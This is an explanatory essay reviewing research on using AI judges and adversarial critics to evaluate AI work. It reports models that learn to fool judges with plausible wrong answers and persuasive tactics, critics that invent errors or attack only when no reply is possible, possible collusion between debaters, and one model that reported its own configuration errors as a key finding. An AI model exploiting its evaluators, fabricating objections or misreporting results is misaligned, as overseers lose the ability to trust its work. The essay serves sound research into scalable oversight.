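The models barely improved at the tasks themselves, so the increase comes from exploiting the judge. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase.

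The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and with the trained model they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model argued for its wrong answers more consistently, and its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

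The models learned to satisfy the automatic substitute and never trained on these evaluators' judgements, yet what they learned also worked on people. This is a bad sign for Christiano's team C, which is supposed to detect exploitation from outside, because a new judge may have the same weaknesses as the old one.

Both models were small, and the study didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability. More time might well have helped, because the official answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. However, those people didn't have a model arguing for the wrong answer.

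### Whether a larger gap protects the judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) varied both the proposer and the judge. The proposers were two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school mathematics. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and stayed fixed during training. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, without the right answer, and output yes or no for whether the solution's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured yes.

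When the smaller proposer trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Therefore, at most 58 per cent of the accepted answers were correct before training, and at most 27 per cent were correct afterwards.

None of the 12 pairings of proposer and judge raised accuracy by more than 0.04, which is close to the margin of error. With the true answers as the reward, the larger proposer gained 0.054. The smaller one didn't detectably improve even then, so the judges weren't the only reason it failed to learn. But true answers left its accuracy about where it had started, whereas weak judges made it much worse. These are the results for the smaller proposer:

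| Judge | Size relative to the proposer | Discrimination before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Proposer's final accuracy (initially 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 3 times | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 times | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 times | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6 times | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.25 |
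| OLMo-2 7B | 15 times | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 times | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 times | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.33 |

Discrimination is the chance that the judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Judges with better discrimination were generally harder to fool, and so was the larger judge within each model family. But even the best judge, about 16 times the proposer's size, accepted nearly three times as many wrong answers after optimisation as before it. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions containing a mistake, such as one in which only the final sum was wrong.

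Because the proposer is the same in every row, a better judge also means a larger gap, so the table can't be used to tell which of the two matters. Wang therefore chose two comparisons between different proposers before running them. In one, the 3-billion judge was further ahead of the small proposer than the 7-billion judge was of the larger one. After about 26 training steps, the 3-billion judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The 7-billion judge, which was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, took about 90 steps to reach that point. If the gap determined how long a judge lasted, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long. The other comparison gave a similar result, with 19 steps against 37.

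Across all 12 pairings, the depth of exploitation had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's discrimination and −0.30 with the gap in ability. This counts against the Elo formula's assumption that only the gap matters, but 12 pairings are too few to rule out that the two correlations are equal.

The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the proposer, which is the employer's situation, because the only judge smaller than its proposer could solve about as many of the problems. All the judges gave one-word answers without reasoning, and each pairing had only two to four runs. Nothing in the training discouraged the proposers from drifting far from their original behaviour. Wang also notes that other researchers have found more accurate mathematics checkers to be exploitable, especially after developers train them further for the job.

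### Second opinions on optimised answers

An employer who suspects that a proposer is exploiting its judge might ask a second judge. Wang took the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted and showed them to a Llama judge not used in training. The Llama judge accepted few of the answers that had passed the weakest Qwen judge, but more of those that had passed the better ones. This may be because only very plausible mistakes pass a good judge, and other judges are likely to accept those too.

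Requiring several judges to agree may not solve this. In a similar experiment with small models, training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. A panel of three judges, whose approval had to be unanimous, still accepted 55 per cent of the resulting errors. Some researchers expect larger or more varied panels to help, but Carro and colleagues note that there has been little empirical work on using them in debates.

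A stronger second judge can also be misled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before deciding with judges that don't, on tasks without checkable answers. Only the models trained against reasoning judges got high marks from a stronger, "gold-standard" judge, but they did so by learning to write outputs that fool AI judges. These outputs also did well on common benchmarks.

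In the small experiment with the panel, changing how the judge worked helped much more. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposer's, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers instead of 71.9 per cent. Using that judge during training prevented the exploitation from developing. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, and Christiano's employer can't do team A's work himself.

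### Giving the proposer an opponent

The debate theorems suggest a different remedy, which is to train a critic alongside the proposer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher after debaters had trained to win, while training a lone advocate to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

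In the experiment closest to Christiano's scheme, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The same model played both proposer and critic, so neither was more capable than the other. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The model was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better. After reading the solution and a short critique, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only for measurement.

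| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. That gain is only about two percentage points, and the comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the true answers. The critic's effect after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, but with one, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Someone without the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training against the judge alone.

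Without a critic, the proposer came to rely on non-mathematical persuasion. One such tactic appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so the proposer had in effect learned to make the judge deliberate less. An employer who sets a long review time should therefore check how the reviewer uses it.

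Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They kept the same model, so this is mostly evidence about deliberation time. The proposer exploited the weakened judge faster. A critique helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply. This suggests that the proposer and critic can do some of the reasoning that a judge has no time for, but that extra rounds don't help a judge that already does this reasoning itself.

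Other changes didn't work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better sped up exploitation, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered the peak. Training on a fifth of the problems suggested that convincing the judge is easier to learn than doing the mathematics. Skill at persuasion carried over well to new problems, probably because a judge makes similar mistakes on all of them, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics.

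These results fit the rule from Elasky and colleagues that a critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic probably gained that advantage as training went on. The results also partly support Christiano's scheme, because a critic no smarter than the proposer was enough to protect a weaker judge for a long time. But the problems were mathematical and had definite answers, and the judge and the teams were closely related models. A human judge and a much more capable AI may differ in ways that this experiment can't capture.

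### When the critic fools the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge gave too much weight to length. If the judge rejects nearly everything, the proposer gets almost the same reward for good and bad solutions and learns little. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. But a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also hide some of the flaws the employer most needs to know about.

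Even short critiques were often misleading. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions included confirming correct solutions, but the critic received no reward for doing so and learned to ignore that instruction. It pointed out real gaps in the proposer's reasoning but also made trivial complaints, and with the hurried judge it often made up errors.

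Kenton and colleagues tested how hard it is to teach a critic to be both right and convincing. They gave the critic fixed solutions to assess and rewarded it using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when it was rewarded for its own verdict, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could often work out the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it.

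Lennie Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and saw much more of this. Their proposer and critic were copies of one Qwen model, and the judge was a smaller Llama model. The proposer's accuracy rose more during training than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in exaggerated terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When each side had an extra round, the critic first praised the solution, then attacked it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, resisted longer but followed the same pattern. The main results come from one run of each arrangement, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems.

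A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. Wells and colleagues suggest that this happens because training still favours the proposer's best answer, even when the judge will probably reject it. Training depends only on how answers compare with each other. If the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the proposer still does better by being correct.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this for a similar reason in their blog post about the DeepMind experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They plan to discard the critique after training and use only the proposer's first answer, so they can tolerate a critic that lies if this makes the proposer more careful. That makes sense for training a proposer, but Christiano's employer has to decide whether to accept a particular idea, so a judge that rejects 80 per cent of sound ideas is a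 serious problem for him. He may be better off using the debates to train team A and a different procedure to judge its plans.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that learning through debate can be brittle, because an unreliable judge may reduce accuracy disproportionately. It also finds that having the two AI systems compete can be worse than having them cooperate. Training still worked with the DeepMind judge, which made many mistakes, so this brittleness does not always make training fail.

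### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Dewi Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment asked in 2026 whether the critic needs optimising at all. They used selection instead of training, which let them vary how strongly they optimised the proposer and the critic separately. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model judged the results. They then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it submitted the best-scoring of up to 20 solutions.

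On programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference to accuracy on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Letting the proposer use the same amount of extra text to reason alone did worse than debate on the programming problems and puzzles but better on the proofs.

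Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that optimising the critic is useless, because the study could easily have missed a small benefit. It used 28 problems, and its estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge may have stopped believing them.

The DeepMind experiment points the other way. In preliminary runs, fixed critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of optimisation. Researchers often measure how far a model has moved from its original behaviour in nats, a unit of information. Picking the best of *n* candidates moves it by

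ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which is about 2 nats for 20 candidates. In Wang's main comparison, the small proposer had moved 5 to 7 nats by the time it was clearly fooling the 3-billion judge, and the larger one had moved 13.5 to 16 nats before it did the same to the 7-billion judge. To get that far by selection alone, the first would have to choose from roughly 400 to 4,000 candidates and the second from 2 million to 20 million.

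This comparison is rough because training and selection change behaviour in different ways, and because on the programming problems, choosing from 20 or fewer candidates was already enough to mislead a judge without a critic. But it shows how an arrangement can pass a test with 20 candidates and still fail in training. It also suggests that a modestly better judge can withstand a far larger search, though the two proposers in Wang's comparison also differed.

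Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough optimisation will defeat any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the process counters it. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together are also a fixed source of reward, so on this view the proposer would eventually learn to get past both. A critic that learns from the proposer's latest tricks is harder to defeat because it keeps changing, but it has to keep trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that if the proposer and critic are already misaligned, they could easily collude to fool the judge.

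## Whether a good enough idea passes any critic

A critic that keeps trying to win will attack sound ideas as well as flawed ones. Christiano hoped that a good enough idea would still look good, however smart the critic was. This can only happen if the proposer has an answer to every objection and the judge can follow the answers. The judge must also be asking whether the idea has a serious flaw rather than whether a better idea exists, because a strong enough critic can nearly always tell him that one does.

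### Serious flaws and better alternatives

Suppose a plan is better than 99 per cent of the plans people could think of for the same job. A critic who thinks of ten random alternatives has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a better one. With 100 alternatives the chance is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. A judge who rejects every plan the critic can improve on will therefore reject nearly everything once the critic is strong enough.

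In *Adversarial collaboration*, Christiano saw this problem but didn't think it was serious, because he would let team A reply or revise its plan and require team B to find significant flaws. Any improvement team B finds shows that the plan isn't the best one, but he thought the employer should at some point accept the plan anyway.

He didn't say where that point was. The cost of replacing the plan is a natural place to put it. In the main example of the stopping rule, each new idea cost about $60,000 in checking and missed flaws. If a replacement would cost the employer that much, he shouldn't reject a plan over a flaw that will cost him $20,000. But he has to add the flaws up, because ten $20,000 flaws are a good reason to look for another plan.

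With this kind of threshold, Christiano's hope is almost true by definition, as long as nobody misleads the judge. If the plan's flaws do less total harm than the threshold, no critic can truthfully show that they do more. The remaining danger is that the judge will overestimate the harm, either by mistake or because team B has exaggerated it.

Making team B show that a flaw is serious also lets some real flaws through. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), language models criticised summaries of short texts, and people who read the criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws in model-written summaries than people who didn't. But the models were better at recognising that their own answers were flawed than at explaining the flaws, and this gap didn't seem to shrink in larger models. Those models are very old now, but Kenton and colleagues' critic had a similar difficulty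 in 2026.

### Answers that the judge can follow

A judge can reject a sound plan because of a false objection if he doesn't understand the reply. Suppose he follows 98 of every 100 replies, and rejects a plan if he can't follow even one. He then accepts a sound plan 82 per cent of the time after ten false objections, 36 per cent after 50 and 2 per cent after 200. Limiting team B to one objection may not help much, since a smart team B can pick the one whose reply is hardest to follow. So either the judge has to be able to follow nearly every reply, or he has to stop treating a single unresolved objection as decisive.

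Psychologists have studied when one person who is right can convince a group. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions that make a solution demonstrable:

- The group agrees on a system for deciding what is correct, such as arithmetic.
- It has enough information to solve the problem. (One equation with two unknowns isn't enough to find either of them.)
- The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
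- The member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it.

They tested this on mathematics problems and found that one correct member was usually enough for the group to get the answer right. In Laughlin's other research, a correct member typically needed support from a second correct member when the answer was harder to demonstrate, and the majority usually prevailed on matters of opinion. If each member of a group of five has a 30 per cent chance of finding the answer alone, the group will be right 83 per cent of the time if one correct member is enough, 47 per cent if it takes two and 16 per cent if it takes three.

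Team A defending a sound plan is like the one group member in the experiments who has the right answer. If it can supply a certificate, team B can't stop the judge from confirming that the plan is sound. Most plans have no certificate, so the outcome depends heavily on how much the judge knows. The experiments probably make team A's task look easier than it is, because everyone in those groups wanted the right answer and nobody was paid to make it look wrong.

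Some of Christiano's other suggestions would make plans easier to defend. He would encourage team A to look for ideas that are "demonstrably bad if they are bad at all". For those ideas, the judge can ignore any objection that an able team B fails to demonstrate. He would also consider hiring people who are only as much smarter than the employer as the job requires, so the employer should be able to follow more of their arguments. The employer could also withhold the reward until he has seen how the idea performs in tests that team B helps design. Such tests could settle whether a bridge will carry a certain load, but not whether an AI is behaving well only because someone is watching.

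### Better information for the critic, worse information for the judge

A theorem the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s seems to support Christiano's hope. It implies that better information never lowers a rational judge's expected payoff, if the information is free. In Blackwell's sense, one source is better than another if you could imitate the worse one by adding random errors to the better one. A judge who has the better source could always add the errors himself, so he can't be worse off.

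But this is a statement about averages, and it doesn't protect any particular idea. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 ideas are sound, and that the judge gains 1 for each sound idea he accepts and loses 4 for each flawed one. He should then accept an idea if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be sound. An honest critic looks at each idea and either objects or doesn't:

| Critic | Sound ideas accepted | Flawed ideas accepted | Judge's total gain |
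|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 900 | 100 | 500 |
| Objects to 60% of flawed ideas and 10% of sound ones | 810 | 40 | 650 |
| Objects to 90% of flawed ideas and 5% of sound ones | 855 | 10 | 815 |
| Never wrong | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The judge gains more with each better critic, as the theorem predicts. However, he accepts fewer sound ideas with the weak critic than with none, and the number rises as the critic improves from there. The stronger critic also rejects some sound ideas that the weaker one would have passed. This happens to about 15 of the 1,000 ideas if the weaker critic's reports are the stronger one's with random errors added. For example, the stronger critic might correctly notice that a bridge has a type of joint that often fails, although the joints in this bridge would have held. If critics are honest, every sound idea passes once the critic is never wrong.

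Blackwell's theorem no longer applies to the critic's information when the critic chooses what to pass on. A better-informed critic may then leave the judge worse informed. Suppose the critic can run tests that a sound idea fails 5 per cent of the time and a flawed idea fails half the time. If the critic runs one test and reports the result, the judge rejects the ideas that fail and gains 655.

Suppose a stronger critic runs 100 tests on each idea. A sound idea will fail about five and a flawed one about 50, so a judge who saw all the results would almost never be wrong. But if the judge only has time to hear about one failed test, a critic who wants the idea rejected can report one for over 99 per cent of the sound ideas and practically all of the flawed ones. A judge who understands this will ignore the critic, accept everything and gain 500, the same as he would with no critic. If he assumes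 that the critic ran only one test, he will reject all but about five of the 900 sound ideas.

The judge could require team B to register every test before running it and to publish all the results. Christiano's rebuttal rounds would also help, because team A could point to the 95 tests that its idea passed, provided it knows about them.

### Papers reviewed by two committees

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested whether papers that pass one group of reviewers would also pass another. In 2014, two committees separately reviewed the same papers, about a tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers that completed the process and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

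The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), the committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers, and rerunning the review would again have changed about half of the accepted list.

In 2021, six papers earned an oral presentation, the highest distinction, from one of the two committees, and the other committee accepted all six. This is encouraging, but six is a very small number. Even if each paper had only a 61 per cent chance of acceptance, all six would pass about one time in 20. Papers that earned a "spotlight", the next rank down, did much worse. The other committee rejected 26 of those 45.

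A simple model helps to show how good a paper has to be. In 2014 the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top 23 per cent, that correlation gives a paper accepted by one committee about an even chance with the other, which matches the real result. For papers of different quality, the model gives these chances:

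| Paper is better than | Chance that a given committee accepts it | Chance that both accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of submissions | 62% | 39% |
| 95% of submissions | 76% | 58% |
| 99% of submissions | 93% | 86% |
| 99.9% of submissions | 99% | 98% |

In this model, a good enough paper passes almost any committee, but it has to be extraordinarily good. If the committees accepted only 5 per cent of papers, a paper better than 99 per cent of submissions would have a 55 per cent chance of being accepted by each one. The analysis of the 2021 experiment similarly suggests that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

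In the model, "quality" means whatever the committees agree on, which might not be actual quality. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both chose papers by the number of references, they would agree with each other but still be wrong.

The spotlight papers also did worse than the model predicts. A paper that one committee scored two standard deviations above average should have had about a two in three chance of passing the other, but only 19 of the 45 spotlight papers did. Perhaps the committees gave spotlights to papers they found exciting, which is partly a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that even in ordinary scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer is, about half of the variation comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

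These experiments are a harsh test of Christiano's hope in one way, because a selective conference compares papers with each other and can reject a sound one for being less interesting than the rest. When the committees disagreed in 2021, the organisers used a rule closer to his and accepted the paper unless the committee that rejected it had found a fatal flaw. In another way the test is too easy, because neither committee was trying to get papers rejected. The 2014 committees were also drawn at random from the same pool of reviewers, so the results show how much luck there is in reviewing, not what happens when the critic gets stronger.

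There is some evidence that reviewers are better at applying a minimum standard than at picking out the best work. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of 414 accepted papers and how many citations they had seven years later. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure, and accepted papers probably differ less in quality than rejected ones, which makes any correlation harder to see. Still, this is a reason for the employer to ask team B whether a plan has a serious flaw rather than how it ranks among all possible plans.

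### How AI critics treat sound work

Early AI critics found many real flaws but also raised many false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. The critic caught far more planted bugs than experienced programmers did, even though they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than the programmers did.

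Critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial claim. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by changing how strongly they favoured longer critiques, though they didn't know which balance was best. When a person edited the critic's comments, the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic's own and contained fewer invented ones.

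They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. Reviewers who were shown its objections agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers that poorly. The critic was finding serious problems that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its objections weren't serious by the reviewers' standard. If the judge had rejected an answer over any objection, it would have thrown out a lot of good ones.

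Newer critics still reject sound work, but the more capable ones don't consistently reject more of it. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected about 20% of the valid proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker gpt-oss-120b each rejected about 5%. On hard problems, critics often reject correct answers because they have got the problem wrong themselves, and more capable critics should make this mistake less often. None of this applies to critics rewarded when work is rejected, like those that won almost every case in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs.

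When a good plan has a serious but fixable flaw, the proposer also has to make use of the criticism, and a stronger critic may not help much with this. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise writing in response to a critic's advice. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, an AI judge rated the advice more highly, but on average the reviser followed it hardly any better and the writing improved hardly any more. In some cases the reviser followed the larger critic's advice less closely than the small critic's. A larger reviser given the same advice followed it substantially better and improved the writing substantially more.

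Kim and colleagues then trained a critic with 8 billion parameters to give advice that a particular reviser could use. It did better than a critic with 120 billion parameters without this training. AI models did most of the scoring, and good writing is partly a matter of taste, so the result may not carry over to engineering plans. But it suggests that Christiano's rounds of revision could fail if team B is so far ahead that team A can't use its criticism. The employer might then reject a plan that team A could have fixed with more useful criticism.

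A critic may also reject good work because it would have done the work differently, and making the critic more capable may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce a model's preference for its own output and can increase it.

This bias does the most harm when the critic's own work is worse than the proposer's, and even the best models can do worse work than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

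In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart for a task on which one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much a model can write) too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A critic that sees nothing wrong with such a report might well object to a better one for leaving out the "finding".

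In Christiano's scheme, the effect of the bias would depend on who proposed the plan. A biased AI critic might reject a person's plan that is better than anything it could have written. If team A and team B are copies of the same model, the bias would make team B too lenient, so it would pass more flawed plans. To look for both problems, the employer can mix in plans whose quality he already knows, written by people and by several models, and compare how often the critic objects to each author's sound and flawed plans.
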